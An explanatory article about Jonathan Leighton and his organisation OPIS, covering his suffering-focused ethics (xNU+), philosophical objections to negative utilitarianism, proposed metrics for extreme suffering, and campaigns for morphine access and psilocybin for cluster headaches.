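# Jonathan Leighton on preventing intense suffering and the future of technology

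## Leighton's career, his first book and the founding of OPIS

Jonathan Leighton is a biochemist by training who writes on ethics. He founded the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS) in Switzerland in 2016 and runs it. He argues that society's highest priority should be to prevent extreme suffering in all sentient beings, meaning those that can have experiences such as pain or pleasure. These include humans and other animals, and may one day include machines. He thinks governments should act on that priority, as should any powerful artificial intelligence that people build.

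Leighton uses "extreme suffering" to mean suffering near or beyond the limit of what anyone can bear, where people may prefer to die. The "intense suffering" in OPIS's name is a broader term that includes extreme suffering.

### From biochemistry to ethics

Leighton earned a bachelor's degree in biochemical sciences from Harvard in 1988 and a doctorate in biochemistry from the University of Basel in 1995, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Jonathan Leighton*, a biography that is promotional but gives clear dates. Leighton (2015), in *The ethics of impact*, recalled that he went into research hoping to improve human welfare by better understanding biological processes. His doctoral work did not directly affect anyone's wellbeing, and he grew more interested in why the world has so much suffering and in what matters at all.

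Before turning to philosophy, Leighton worked in the pharmaceutical and fragrance industries, partly on the molecular basis of smell. He was a marketing manager at Givaudan, a large fragrance company, from 1998 to 2003. From 2005 to 2007 he was a senior consultant at Rochat & Partners, a Geneva communications agency, where he handled clients in global health and biotechnology, including the Gates Foundation. According to the Lifeboat Foundation biography, this period brought him back to issues he cared about. He has worked independently as a writer, speaker and consultant since October 2007.

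Neither of his degrees is in philosophy, and he approaches ethics much as a scientist might. In a podcast interview released by Sentientism in February 2024, *If you combine rationality and compassion you have the essence*, he described growing up with a "naturalistic, mechanistic" view of the world. He said he tries to avoid words such as "ought" and "should" and to start from what people can truthfully say about experience. His years in communications probably influenced his later work too, since he has put much of his effort into films, talks, policy papers and campaigns.

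### *The Battle for Compassion*

Algora Publishing published Leighton's first book, *The Battle for Compassion: Ethics in an Apathetic Universe*, in September 2011. The book is 260 pages long, and its central question is "What matters?" Its published description presents threats to human survival and the persistence of intense suffering as "closely intertwined issues with similar underlying causes". If so, a society that dealt with those causes would become both safer and kinder, without having to choose between the two goals. Testing this claim would require identifying the shared causes and finding out whether removing them reduces both problems.

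Leighton's 2015 essay sets out the book's main ethical argument, though it does not take up that claim. He begins by writing that people value the planet's beauty and diversity, but that everything else matters only because of conscious beings and their experiences. Other sentient beings have needs much like ours and happen to live in different circumstances, he argues, so ethics means giving them the same consideration we give ourselves. He regards this as a version of the Golden Rule.

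Leighton argues that if some experiences are so painful or distressing that we would do anything to avoid them, society should do its best to spare others from them. He therefore considers torture, armed conflict, horrible diseases and extreme poverty more urgent than other causes. He adds that people who can choose how to use their time and money should help as many beings as they can, instead of following convenience or the wish for recognition. Because many animals can suffer extremely, he considers the food industry's treatment of them one of today's central moral problems.

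Much of this is hard to reject, partly because Leighton makes easy comparisons, weighing intense suffering against higher economic output and museums' purchases of expensive art. Schooling, or saving people who would otherwise die painlessly, would have been a harder test of how far the priority extends. The argument also needs the Golden Rule to get from a fact about me, that I would do anything to escape an experience, to the moral demand that society prevent it in others. A reader can accept that step and still think intense suffering is one urgent matter among several.

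The advice to help the greatest number can also conflict with the concern for the worst suffering. Suppose a charity can either end the agony of ten patients or cure ten thousand people of a mild headache. Counting beings favours curing the headaches, while the argument from unbearable experience favours helping the ten patients. Leighton returned to this difficulty in his second book, in a section on intensity versus number of instances.

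He made a 20-minute film of the same name in 2015. In an interview with the Charles Marlow website after a screening in Mallorca, he said he had produced it on his laptop, with some animation by a studio in Palma. He hoped it would reach people who would never read a 250-page book. The film has French, Spanish and Arabic subtitles. Its message, like the essay's, is that reducing intense suffering, including that of animals, should come first.

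### Two kinds of utilitarianism, and a "plus"

An early label for the position in the book was "negative utilitarianism plus". Classical utilitarianism holds that the best act yields the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarianism counts only the suffering. The EA Forum's *Negative utilitarianism* entry defines the standard version as the view that an act is right if and only if it leads to less suffering than any alternative.

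Classical and negative utilitarians can disagree about, for example, whether a town should pay for a festival that gives 10,000 people a happy evening or for pain relief for one patient who will otherwise spend a week in agony. Nobody will suffer from missing the festival. If each happy evening counts as 1 unit of happiness and the week of agony as 1,000 units of suffering, the total for the festival is 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000. The total for the pain relief is zero, since it removes the agony but adds no happiness. A classical utilitarian who accepts these numbers would choose the festival, while a negative utilitarian would choose the pain relief because it leaves no suffering, compared with 1,000 units if the town holds the festival.

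The result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. In a 2018 post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Leighton pointed out that a classical utilitarian can give a single case of extreme suffering overwhelming weight. If the agony is rated at 20,000 units, classical and negative utilitarians both favour the patient, but a classical utilitarian would favour the festival again if it were for 30,000 people. The real disagreement is that a negative utilitarian would favour the patient however large the festival was.

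Negative utilitarianism is one of several suffering-focused views, which give the most moral weight to relieving suffering, but not always all of it. In an overview of these views, Knutsson and Vinding reserve the term "strong" negative utilitarianism for impartial views on which only minimising suffering or ill-being matters. They also trace concern for suffering beyond modern Western philosophy, to Buddhist writers such as Shantideva in the eighth century.

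The "plus" deals with a problem in the strong view: because an empty world has no suffering, someone who cares only about suffering has no reason to prefer a world with people. A short notice of the book on the forum LessWrong, also titled *The Battle for Compassion*, described Leighton's position as negative utilitarianism that also values existence. One reader asked whether this meant a constant utility minus the pain a person feels. Another objected that a view with any positive values is not negative utilitarianism.

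Both were reacting to a notice of a few lines, but the objection is a good one. The first reader's guess can be written as *c* − *s*, where *c* is a fixed value for being alive and *s* is the person's suffering. If *c* is 10, a hundred people who do not suffer at all add up to 1,000, enough to cancel the patient's week of agony. Negative utilitarianism is meant to rule out this kind of trade-off, so the "plus" cannot be another quantity in the sum if the view is to remain a form of negative utilitarianism. Leighton's later version, which he calls xNU+, puts the prevention of extreme suffering and the human wish to live and thrive on separate ethical levels.

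### Ties to effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. In *New book*, a January 2023 forum post announcing *The Tango of Ethics*, Leighton wrote that he had some of his earliest conversations with its members about ten years before. From 2014 to 2016 he sat on the advisory council of GBS Switzerland, a think tank for science and ethics that later became the Effective Altruism Foundation. GBS Switzerland promoted his film and republished his essay, which praised effective altruism for its concrete advice on using resources well.

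Leighton kept his ties to effective altruism after that role ended. He wrote in 2018 that OPIS had "close ties to the EA community", and he argued for funding its work on pain by the movement's own criteria, which are a problem's scale, its neglect by others and the chance of solving it. On his forum profile, under the name jonleighton, he mentions a workshop in the Swiss Alps that he helped organise for effective altruists who prioritise reducing suffering. He has also spoken at the movement's conferences, and at one in Melbourne in September 2023 Adam Ford interviewed him for the channel Science, Technology & the Future. He has also appeared on Caryn Hartglass's radio programme *It's All About Food* and on *The Humanimal Connection* podcast.

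Leighton both participates in the effective altruism movement and criticizes it. In the 2023 announcement, he complained that many effective altruists had carried everyday intuitions about "good", "bad" and "value" into their reasoning without examining them. In the Sentientism interview, he said one result was the wish to put happiness and suffering on a single numerical scale, as though enough happiness could make up for suffering.

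This matters most when effective altruists think about the far future. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists worry above all about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, because so many future lives could be at stake. Someone who counts the happiness of those lives will see their loss as immensely bad, but Leighton does not. In his 2018 post, he thought it impossible to compare pain relief directly with work on existential risk, since the two rest on different scales of value. He cares about future beings, but he holds that it is reasonable to try to preserve a future only if it reflects the importance of preventing intense suffering.

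### OPIS and its move from pain relief to governance

OPIS is a non-profit association with its official seat in Geneva. It relies on private donations and is tax-exempt in Switzerland as a public-benefit organisation. It describes itself as a "think-and-do tank", and Leighton, its executive director, called it small in 2018.

He wrote then that he had founded it to persuade people that preventing suffering, in humans and other beings, should be an ethical priority, and to tackle some of the particular causes. In a statement from March of that year, which appears in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Ending the Agony* (2018), OPIS said more starkly that nothing matters more than preventing or relieving suffering, with the highest priority for those who suffer most intensely. OPIS says it uses the word "intense" because most people will put up with some suffering as part of life, and an organisation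 that tried to oppose all of it could easily lose sight of the cases in which life becomes unbearable.

OPIS also holds that equal degrees of suffering matter equally, whoever suffers. Given the number of animals on factory farms, it concludes that money often achieves the most when spent on work for animals. Its first initiatives were nevertheless for humans, and concerned access to morphine for people dying of cancer in poorer countries and, later, to certain psychedelics for people with cluster headaches, which are excruciatingly painful. According to Leighton's forum profile, OPIS has worked on factory farming "to a lesser extent", through postings and talks.

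OPIS defends the mix by saying that a pragmatic approach has to address human suffering too. Leighton explained more specifically in 2018 that OPIS was drawn to pain relief because extreme physical pain is agonizing and morphine is effective against it. That is a sensible way for a small group to choose a first project, but it means that OPIS chose its early work at least as much for the opportunity to help as for its own ranking of where the most suffering lies.

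OPIS's emphasis has since moved towards governance. *Help OPIS Prevent Intense Suffering*, a summer fundraising appeal (Leighton, 2020), listed cluster headaches first, then morphine, then the abuse of animals, and put "ethical governance" last, with plans for a white paper and some workshops. *OPIS Autumn 2024 Fundraiser* (Leighton, 2024) opened with compassionate governance, OPIS's term for government that listens to the needs of all sentient beings and gives priority to preventing intense suffering, and described the pain campaigns as work that OPIS was "continuing". OPIS published a guide to compassionate governance in June 2025 and now calls the promotion of these ethics and principles its primary focus. Donor appeals are better evidence of what an organisation wants to emphasise than of how it divides its money, but according to Leighton's forum profile, more of the effort is also going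 into government decision-making.

His goals changed less than his methods. In the 2015 essay, written before OPIS existed, he already called for new economic and decision-making structures that would put preventing intense suffering first. He told Sentientism in 2024 that specific interventions had been the starting point, but that anyone who wants as much influence as possible over future suffering has to promote the ethical fundamentals more broadly.

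The reasoning is plausible, since a government that took suffering seriously would presumably fix its morphine rules along with much else. But success becomes harder to recognise. Campaigners for morphine can point to a change in a country's regulations and to patients who get the drug, whereas a campaign to change what governments care about may run for decades before anyone can tell whether it had an effect.

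## Why extreme suffering comes first, and what that implies about human survival

In his second book, *The Tango of Ethics* (2023), Leighton sets out the ethical fundamentals he wants governments to adopt. His main commitment in the book is that "existence does not justify extreme suffering". He bases this on a few claims about experience, which also lead him to an unusual position on human survival. He holds that an empty universe would not be bad, but that people have good reasons to keep this world going.

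### From experience to urgency

Leighton's first premise, as in his 2015 essay, is that only subjective experience matters in itself. He told Sentientism that "without subjective experience there's nothing for anything to matter to".

Leighton's reason doesn't fully support his premise. Perhaps nothing could matter in a universe without minds, but the minds that do exist may care about more than their own experiences. A woman may want her husband to be faithful, not just to believe that he is. Leighton answers that people care about such things because they expect them to bring happiness or meaning, but many people would deny this of themselves.

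Leighton then divides experiences by whether there is any urgency to change them. Someone in agony needs it to stop, while someone who is happy has no comparable need. There is also no urgency to change a place where nobody exists, such as a barren, rocky planet in a distant solar system. People may long to fill it with life, but he says that urge is their own and doesn't reflect any need on the planet. The philosopher Karl Popper had drawn a similar contrast. In a passage that Knutsson (2016) quotes, Popper wrote that suffering "makes a direct moral appeal", and he denied that people whose lives are already going well make a comparable claim on others to become happier still.

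The planet example shows that emptiness harms nobody. A classical utilitarian can agree and still think the planet would be better with joyful creatures on it, because one state can be better than another even if the worse one has no victims. Leighton avoids this conclusion largely through his use of the word "matters". In *The Tango of Ethics* he reduces all ethical concerns to suffering, but he counts something as mattering only if there is "inherent urgency to change it", which makes the claim nearly true by definition. He still needs a reason to think ethics should follow urgency alone, and the example persuades only readers who already share his reaction to it.

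Leighton distinguishes extreme suffering from milder kinds because people experiencing it may prefer not to exist, and some kill themselves to escape it. Urgency does not distinguish it, since an itch also calls for relief.

### Whether happiness can make up for agony

OPIS says that intense suffering "cannot be formally 'cancelled out' simply by adding more happiness elsewhere". The word "elsewhere" matters because Leighton does not object to a climber risking frostbite to reach a summit. He regards a voluntary choice as fundamentally different from imposing suffering on others.

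*Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, a 2013 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, pointed out that people constantly trade discomfort for pleasure, for instance by sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time. In a long reply, Knutsson answers that a healthy person running for a bus may not be suffering, and that many such efforts prevent other suffering. Leighton does not need either answer, because the priority he gives to preventing intense suffering does not extend to small discomforts.

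Whether enough happiness can always compensate for a harm depends partly on whether finite numbers can represent both. If they can, enough happiness always outweighs the harm, as it did when the festival grew to 30,000 people. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* describes an argument that there is no compelling reason to assume that a finite number can represent every harm.

One alternative is what philosophers call a lexical ordering, which ranks outcomes first by extreme suffering and uses everything else only to break ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before looking at the rest. A world with one torture and a trillion happy days then ranks below a world with neither. This ordering is consistent, so nobody can refute Leighton by arithmetic. But it only expresses the judgement that nothing makes up for torture, and that judgement needs separate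 support.

In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding considers the verdict of sufferers themselves, some of whom find their suffering so unbearable that they believe no happiness could outweigh it. He acknowledges that we can imagine a pleasure so great that the person feeling it would judge it worth even the worst suffering, which would contradict the sufferers' verdict. But he thinks it reasonable to doubt that such pleasures exist. He may be right about humans as they are now. Someone who recovers from agony may also judge it differently a year later, and it is not obvious which verdict should prevail. The answer depends on whether the two verdicts come from the same person in any deep sense.

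### Personal identity

Leighton thinks they do not. He calls the idea of a self that is stable over time and separate from others an illusion. In the Sentientism interview he discussed three views of the self. Closed individualism is the everyday belief that each person is a distinct entity who passes through life. Open individualism is the view that we are all one subject, and empty individualism is the view that there are only momentary slices of consciousness. He regards the last two as different ways of looking at the same issue, and he thinks either leads to concern for all suffering. If no lasting self connects a woman to her own agony next year, she has no deeper reason to prevent it than to prevent a stranger's.

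OPIS concludes that rationality alone could in principle justify compassion, but it concedes that rational argument is usually not enough and that campaigners have to appeal to empathy.

However, open and empty individualism have different implications for compensation. Under open individualism, everyone is one subject, so the torture of one person and the joy of a million others all happen to that subject. The trade starts to resemble the climber's, which helps the classical utilitarian. Under empty individualism, only moments exist, so joy at one moment does not compensate for torture at another, even in the same body. Leighton's case against compensation therefore fits empty individualism much better than open individualism. His distinction between accepting pain and imposing it on others also relies on separate persons, which he calls illusory. He accepts part of this tension, since he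 says people derive much of the meaning in their lives from closed individualism and that both perspectives have to coexist.

### Ethics without "ought"

Leighton avoids "ought" and "should", which affects what he can say about human survival. He ranks states of the world without telling people what to do. He thinks people can state clearly whether a state of the world is good or bad, but that "we're on shakier ground" when judging actions. He builds on rationality and compassion rather than moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks or feels. OPIS similarly regards labels such as "right" and "wrong" as a distraction.

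Leighton probably cannot avoid commands altogether, because telling society what its highest priority should be is telling it what to do, whatever words he uses. Agony also gives the sufferer a motive to end it, but it motivates a bystander only if the bystander has compassion or accepts the argument about identity.

### xNU+ and the tango

Leighton calls the resulting position xNU+, and OPIS explains the label. The *x* refers to extreme or intense suffering, as opposed to pinpricks or the occasional headache, so ten patients in agony come before ten thousand people with mild headaches. *N* stands for "negative", the traditional term for a focus on suffering. *U* stands for utilitarianism "only in the narrow sense of optimising impact", which means caring about results without adding happiness and suffering together. The plus stands for recognising that people need and want happy, meaningful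 lives, and that a workable ethics has to leave room for this and for some of their moral intuitions.

The tango is the interplay between two outlooks that one person can hold. As a detached agent, the person wants to prevent unbearable suffering wherever it occurs, and as a human being, they want to live, thrive and find meaning. For example, a mother with a thousand francs could pay for her daughter's music camp or for morphine for strangers abroad who are dying of cancer. As a detached agent, she would pay for the morphine.

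Leighton does not want the detached agent to prevail every time. He warns in *The Tango of Ethics* that strictly applying utilitarianism would conflict with people's intuitions and "make the world seem totally absurd". Thwarting those intuitions would also cause frustration and a sense of injustice, which he writes are themselves suffering and can lead to conflict and far worse suffering. He admits that the metaphor may seem frustratingly vague, and it gives the mother no rule for deciding. OPIS accepts that a definite answer is often impossible without relying on intuitions or arbitrary decisions.

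### Human survival

Leighton does not think non-existence is bad in itself, because on a lifeless planet there is nobody to lack anything. He told Sentientism that antinatalism, the view that it is better not to bring new beings into existence, is "an entirely valid perspective". He said that there has been enormous suffering for hundreds of millions of years, and that nobody who understood what that meant would have willingly created such a world.

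But the world already exists, and Leighton asks what is reasonable from this point on. He has several reasons for working against extinction. A disaster large enough to threaten humanity would cause widespread suffering whether or not it killed everyone. People alive today do not want to die in one, and many want sentient life to continue. Only humans can do anything about the suffering of wild animals. He believes humanity could survive and flourish if it used technology correctly, but he supports its survival only if it takes preventing intense suffering seriously in the future.

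These reasons differ from those of many longtermists. A longtermist who counts the happiness of future generations will think a disaster that kills everyone is vastly worse than one that kills 99% of humanity. In terms of Leighton's concern for the victims, it is worse only because it also kills the last 1%. Any further difference has to come from people's wish that life should go on, and from what the survivors might do about suffering.

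His position also depends on a forecast of future suffering. In *The Tango of Ethics* he writes that humans still torture and abuse animals by the billions and that the numbers are increasing. If this went on for centuries, his condition for preserving the future would not be met. He does not conclude that anyone should then help to end that future, and he told Sentientism that a focus on suffering "doesn't mean that there's any kind of obligation to take destructive steps". His view therefore implies that some futures are not reasonable to preserve but that nobody is obliged to destroy them. Critics of negative utilitarianism have long doubted that anyone can hold such a position consistently.

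### The objection that it favours ending the world

The philosopher R. N. Smart introduced the term "negative utilitarianism" in a 1958 article. According to Knutsson, the article also contained the most discussed argument against the view, that a negative utilitarian would have a duty to blow up the world. Ord repeated the argument, adding that even a violent end would involve little suffering compared with everyday life.

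Leighton can reply that he ranks states, not actions, so the ranking creates no duty. This is not much reassurance, because someone who has no duty to end the world may still be permitted to end it, and most people want an ethics that forbids it. He can also point to the plus, which takes account of people's wish to live, though how much that helps depends on why their wish counts.

Other defenders reply that classical utilitarians face the same objection. Knutsson cites the "replacement argument": a utilitarian who wants the greatest total of happiness cannot object to painlessly killing everyone alive if equally happy people, who would not otherwise have lived, take their place. According to *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, non-human animals probably dominate the value of today's world because there are so many of them, and their average welfare is probably negative.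 A classical utilitarian who accepts both estimates should also rank today's world below an empty one, and would have to defend its survival by hoping for a better future. This reply is effective against Ord, who was sympathetic to utilitarianism, but not against critics who believe that people have a right not to be killed, since they can reject both theories.

The philosopher David Pearce, a negative utilitarian, told HedWeb that he is not "plotting Armageddon" and wants to engineer a future of superhuman bliss. He said most audiences recoil when he admits he thinks non-existence would have been better than life as evolution made it. There are also strong practical reasons not to try to end the world. An attempt would probably fail, leave survivors in misery and discredit everyone who works to relieve suffering.

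Those reasons are convincing in the real world but do not apply to a hypothetical button that would end all life instantly and without warning. Pressing it would cause no pain or fear, and nobody would remain to feel frustrated. In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen took negative utilitarian arguments for extinction seriously but maintained that we should still believe extinction would be very bad.

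### The objection from slightly milder pains

Another objection is to the idea that unbearable suffering differs in kind from lesser suffering. Suppose one person is tortured for an hour at a pain level of 100, and we then repeatedly lower the pain by one point and multiply the number of people by ten.

| Step | People in pain for an hour | Pain level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |
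| 10 | 10 billion | 90 |
| 11 | 100 billion | 89 |
| 90 | 10⁹⁰ | 10 (a mild headache) |

Each step seems to make things worse, since ten people suffering at level 99 is surely worse than one person suffering at level 100. If every step does, and if "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, then enough mild headaches are worse than torture. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject a step. If unbearable suffering begins at level 90 and always takes priority, then one person's suffering at level 90 matters more than that of 100 billion people at level 89, although hardly anyone could tell the two pains apart. Ord called this kind of jump "a very strange discontinuity".

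Knutsson replies that the boundary need not be sharp. Some people are bald and others are not, yet losing a single hair never makes someone bald, and the same could be true of unbearable pain. This is a good answer to the objection that a threshold must fall at one exact point. It is less helpful to someone choosing between neighbouring rows of the table, because a blurred boundary leaves the right choice unclear.

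Knutsson also suggests that the value of happiness might have a ceiling. If all possible happiness is worth at most a million units, it can make up for 500,000 units of suffering but not two million. That would explain why happiness cannot compensate for torture, but a ceiling on happiness does not affect the table, which contains only pains.

Leighton answers that something real changes at the threshold, because a person in unbearable pain would rather die than go on. He treats the numbers on pain scales as category labels, not equal steps. On this view the threshold is not arbitrary, though it varies from person to person. He still has to explain why one person just past it should outweigh 100 billion who are almost there. OPIS uses softer wording, recommending a focus, all else being equal, on the most intense suffering and on situations that affect the most individuals. If a larger number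 of people can sometimes outweigh more intense suffering near the threshold, Leighton avoids the absurd result of ranking one person above 100 billion, but he then accepts the first steps of the series and needs a reason to reject later ones.

However, if his critics accept every step, they have to say that some number of mild headaches is worse than an hour of torture. Many people will find that at least as hard to believe as the threshold, which is probably the best argument for the threshold.

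### What the plus adds

The remaining objection is that if the "plus" in xNU+ gives life and happiness a value of their own, the view is no longer negative utilitarianism, and otherwise the plus is only a practical concession. A reader raised the first half of this objection in a comment on the LessWrong notice of Leighton's first book. The objection matters more for xNU+, because Leighton relies on the plus to explain why people may go on living and protecting their future.

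Other negative utilitarians have openly accepted the second option. *Why do you reject negative utilitarianism* calls it a straw man to say that they do not value life or positive states. They value both as means of reducing suffering, since a rested, hopeful doctor, for example, relieves more pain than a desperate one. This can lead them to put substantial effort into protecting life and positive states.

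Much of what Leighton writes fits this reading. In *The Tango of Ethics*, he argues for respecting intuitions, including those in favour of continuing life and against knowingly causing harm, on the grounds that ignoring them leads to suffering. OPIS says people need space to thrive if they are "to be effective as ethical agents of change". According to the description of his 2023 talk to effective altruists in Australia (Leighton 2024, *Unexpected value*), he would acknowledge "the important role of our intuitions", but the description doesn't specify whether they matter in themselves.

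If the plus in xNU+ is only a means of reducing suffering, the view is still a form of negative utilitarianism, but it offers no objection to pressing the painless button, since nobody would be left to suffer from thwarted intuitions. Leighton sometimes describes the wish to exist and thrive as more than a means, calling it one of "the two essential aspects of the tango". If that wish counts for its own sake, he has a reason not to press the button, but he then has to say how much it counts, for example when parents want a child but know there is some chance the child will suffer unbearably.

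Leighton could also treat the plus as a set of limits on what people may do to one another. People would not have to sacrifice their whole lives to relieve suffering, and they would not be allowed to kill others. These limits would forbid pressing the button. Happiness would still add nothing to the ranking of outcomes, so the negative part of the theory would stay intact. But he would have to give up the claim that such limits matter only because ignoring them causes suffering.

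## Measuring and relieving extreme pain

A government that wanted to prioritize reducing extreme suffering would have to know who is suffering and how badly. Leighton thinks the measures health economists rely on show this poorly, and he has proposed others. OPIS has also campaigned for two kinds of drug that relieve extreme pain.

### What the standard measures miss

A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. A disability-adjusted life-year (DALY) is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness, with each condition weighted between 0 and 1. A wellbeing-adjusted life-year (WELLBY) is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year.

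Leighton objects in *The Tango of Ethics* that neither the QALY nor the DALY measures suffering directly. Anencephaly, a fatal condition in which part of the brain is missing, is completely disabling but appears to cause no suffering. An illness that causes agony for an hour a day but lets the patient work the rest of the time gets a low disability weight. If such a patient commits suicide, the years of life lost add far more to the DALY count than the pain that led to the suicide. He also complains that researchers set the weights by asking healthy people to compare conditions they do not have.

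Leighton considers the WELLBY an improvement because it relies on how people rate their own lives. But it treats every one-point change as equal, and he thinks reducing someone's pain from 10 to 8 probably matters far more than reducing it from 3 to 1.

Cluster headaches show the problem because the attacks are excruciating but short. Suppose a patient has 200 attacks a year, each lasting 45 minutes. She spends 150 hours, or 6.25 days, in extreme pain. If her wellbeing is normally 7 and falls to 0 during attacks, her average for the year drops by 7 × 150 / 8,760, or about 0.12 points. Someone whose wellbeing slips from 7 to 6 for six weeks loses about as much. Parra (2025), in *How much should we value averting a Day Lived in Extreme Suffering*, gives £13,000 as the value of one WELLBY in the UK. At that price, a treatment that stopped all her attacks would be worth about £1,560 a year.

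This is a little unfair to the WELLBY, since researchers normally ask people how satisfied they are with their lives instead of averaging their wellbeing hour by hour. A patient who dreads the next attack might answer 3. But in OPIS's survey, 42 people who currently had cluster headaches rated their life satisfaction at 5.5 on average, compared with 4.8 for all respondents. Many of the 42 came from patient groups, which may have helped them cope. They may also have been judging their lives by much more than pain, in which case their answers were accurate but a poor guide to how much agony they were in.

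### Leighton's alternatives

The Lancet Commission on Palliative Care and Pain Relief had already proposed a suffering-adjusted life-year, modelled on the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY). Leighton suggests leaving out the years lost to death, since the dead do not suffer, and reporting two narrower measures alongside the result.

| Metric | What it counts | The illustrative patient |
|---|---|---|
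| Years Lived with Suffering (YLS) | All suffering, weighted by its degree | Depends on the weights |
| Years Lived with Severe Suffering (YLSS) | Time at about 7/10 and above | 0.017 years |
| Days Lived with Extreme Suffering (DLES) | Time at about 9/10 and above | 6.25 days |

He counts extreme suffering in days so that short episodes aren't overlooked. The patient's six days of agony would be easy to miss if they were recorded as 0.017 years.

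The two narrower measures depend heavily on their thresholds. A drug that lowered the pain of every attack from 9 to 8 would remove all 6.25 of the patient's DLES but leave her YLSS unchanged, and a drug that lowered it from 10 to 9 would change neither. In a trial at Yale, participants' attacks lasted 44.6 minutes on average, almost exactly as long as in the example, but their average pain was 5.8 out of 10, which would not count even as severe. Some attacks were presumably much worse, so anyone using these metrics needs to know the pain of each attack.

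People may also mean different things by "10". Leighton proposes defining it as literally unbearable pain. He suggests calibrating the scale with people who have had several kinds of severe pain, such as cluster headache patients who have also given birth or had kidney stones or gunshot wounds.

The main drawback of his approach is that using several metrics makes interventions harder to compare. If one programme prevents 1,000 days of extreme suffering and another prevents 20 years of severe suffering, a ministry that can fund only one has to decide how many days of extreme suffering are worth a year of severe suffering. Leighton designed separate metrics to avoid adding up such different things. He acknowledged on the EA Forum that they would complicate cost-effectiveness comparisons but did not think this was a valid reason to reject them. He is right that a single number can conceal a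 difficult choice, but the ministry's decision will still imply an exchange rate, even an unstated one. Parra accepts this and considers how much preventing one DLES should be worth.

Leighton writes in *The Tango of Ethics* that the metrics are meant only to make the worst suffering more visible, not to cause "any major shift in resources" away from patients who suffer moderately. This is a much weaker demand than making extreme suffering society's highest priority, but it is easier for a health ministry to accept.

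### The suffering survey

In 2024 OPIS began collecting data for these metrics through a survey. According to Ramsey in *Participants Sought for Wide-Ranging Survey on Global Suffering*, the survey was anonymous and took 5 to 15 minutes, and OPIS hoped for 5,000 to 10,000 respondents by the end of the year. OPIS kept it open until March 2025 and received 485 responses, less than a tenth of the lower target. OPIS now describes the survey as a pilot.

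Respondents first marked which of more than 110 diseases and experiences had ever caused them significant suffering. They then chose up to three of the worst and estimated how much of a year they had spent suffering at levels of 4 and above, 7 and above, and 9 and above. They also rated how they felt at that moment.

The 45 people who gave usable answers about cluster headaches reported an average of 112 days of extreme suffering a year. Parra had earlier estimated about one day per patient per year, based on the pain of individual attacks. His estimate was lower partly because he left out fear and distress between attacks and allowed for treatment and milder attacks. But when Leighton worked through a simplified case in which every patient has three hours of severe attacks a day, either for three months or all year, the average was still only about 17 days. He concluded that respondents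 had probably overstated the time severalfold, partly by assigning the intensity of their worst moments to long stretches of the year.

The sample was self-selected too. OPIS approached patient groups, and a call for respondents on the EA Forum, signed Jonathan, invited people who had suffered significantly and asked readers to pass it on. This is a reasonable way to find people with rare conditions but a poor way to estimate how much a typical patient suffers. For example, 101 respondents had experienced tinnitus, a ringing or other sound in the ears with no outside source, but only 13 chose it as one of their worst sources of suffering. Those 13 reported an average of 119 days of extreme suffering a year, slightly more than the cluster headache patients. Tinnitus can apparently be terrible for some people, but multiplying 119 days by the number of people who have it would give far too high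 a total.

The survey also missed some of the suffering that OPIS cares about most. It did not capture people dying of cancer without adequate pain relief, and people are unlikely to complete a survey during a cluster headache attack.

### Morphine in poorer countries

Many people dying of cancer cannot get morphine. The African Palliative Care Association (APCA, 2025) reports in its atlas that in 48 of 54 African countries, fewer than 30% of primary care facilities have fast-acting oral morphine. Low income does not fully explain the shortage, because Rwanda and Uganda supply the drug free and more than 70% of their facilities have it. APCA recommends changing restrictive laws, letting nurses prescribe opioids and improving supply chains.

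OPIS argued for access to morphine at a UN Human Rights Council event in 2018. Such events can bring an issue to diplomats' attention, but their effect on patients is almost impossible to trace. OPIS's work in Burkina Faso is easier to assess.

In 2017, the anaesthesiologist Martin Lankoandé founded the association Hospice Burkina to establish palliative care in Burkina Faso. Palliative care relieves the pain and other symptoms of serious illness. The association wanted to hold a national conference, but the health ministry would not pay for it. *Palliative Care Development in Burkina Faso* (Lankoandé, Ouédroago and colleagues, 2021) reports that an online appeal with OPIS raised €10,000 towards the costs. More than 100 people attended the conference in December 2019. According to OPIS's *Burkina Faso takes major step forward on palliative care and pain relief*, the health minister promised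 to carry out the recommendations.

By August 2021 the ministry had ordered 5 kg of morphine powder to make into syrup, enough to give about 900 people 60 mg a day for three months. Lankoandé and colleagues also reported that palliative services were starting in the capital and that parliament was considering a law on the right to such care. But the country still had no national strategy, and campaigners had to start again each time the health minister changed.

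Later reports from outside the partnership are less encouraging. In *It's a Start!*, Ramsey described a separate training project in Burkina Faso, coordinated by Eric Some. The project trained 33 people instead of the planned 15, but he struggled even to get a meeting with a minister. Public hospitals had morphine that they could not or would not share, and he decided to focus on private care because the public sector was not ready. APCA found palliative care only in some parts of the country. It does not list Burkina Faso among the ten countries with a stand-alone palliative care strategy or the six that reported preparing a national plan, though the country may have included palliative care in a broader health plan.

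OPIS says the collaboration led to "the launch of a process" to introduce a national programme with access to morphine. That fairly describes 2019 to 2021, but the process seems to have stalled. OPIS helped pay for a conference that the government would not fund, and the morphine order followed. Leighton told the conference that its success would ultimately depend on how many patients it spared from suffering, but neither OPIS nor Hospice Burkina gives that number in its account.

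### The first Canadian patient

The clearest success of OPIS's cluster headache campaign involved Jody Lance, a Canadian who had tried many conventional treatments without lasting relief. He found that small doses of "magic mushrooms", whose active ingredient is the psychedelic psilocybin, did not cause hallucinations and let him leave the house again.

In July 2023 Lance and his neurologist, William Davenport, applied for psilocybin under a Canadian programme that gives patients emergency access to unapproved drugs. Health Canada, the national health department, refused. In May 2024 the Federal Court (2024) found the refusal unreasonable because the official had not dealt with the main arguments and had ignored Lance's constitutional rights. The judge sent the request back for a new decision, but did not rule that psilocybin works or order Health Canada to supply it. Health Canada then approved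 the request, and DoubleBlind reported that Lance was the first cluster headache patient to gain access.

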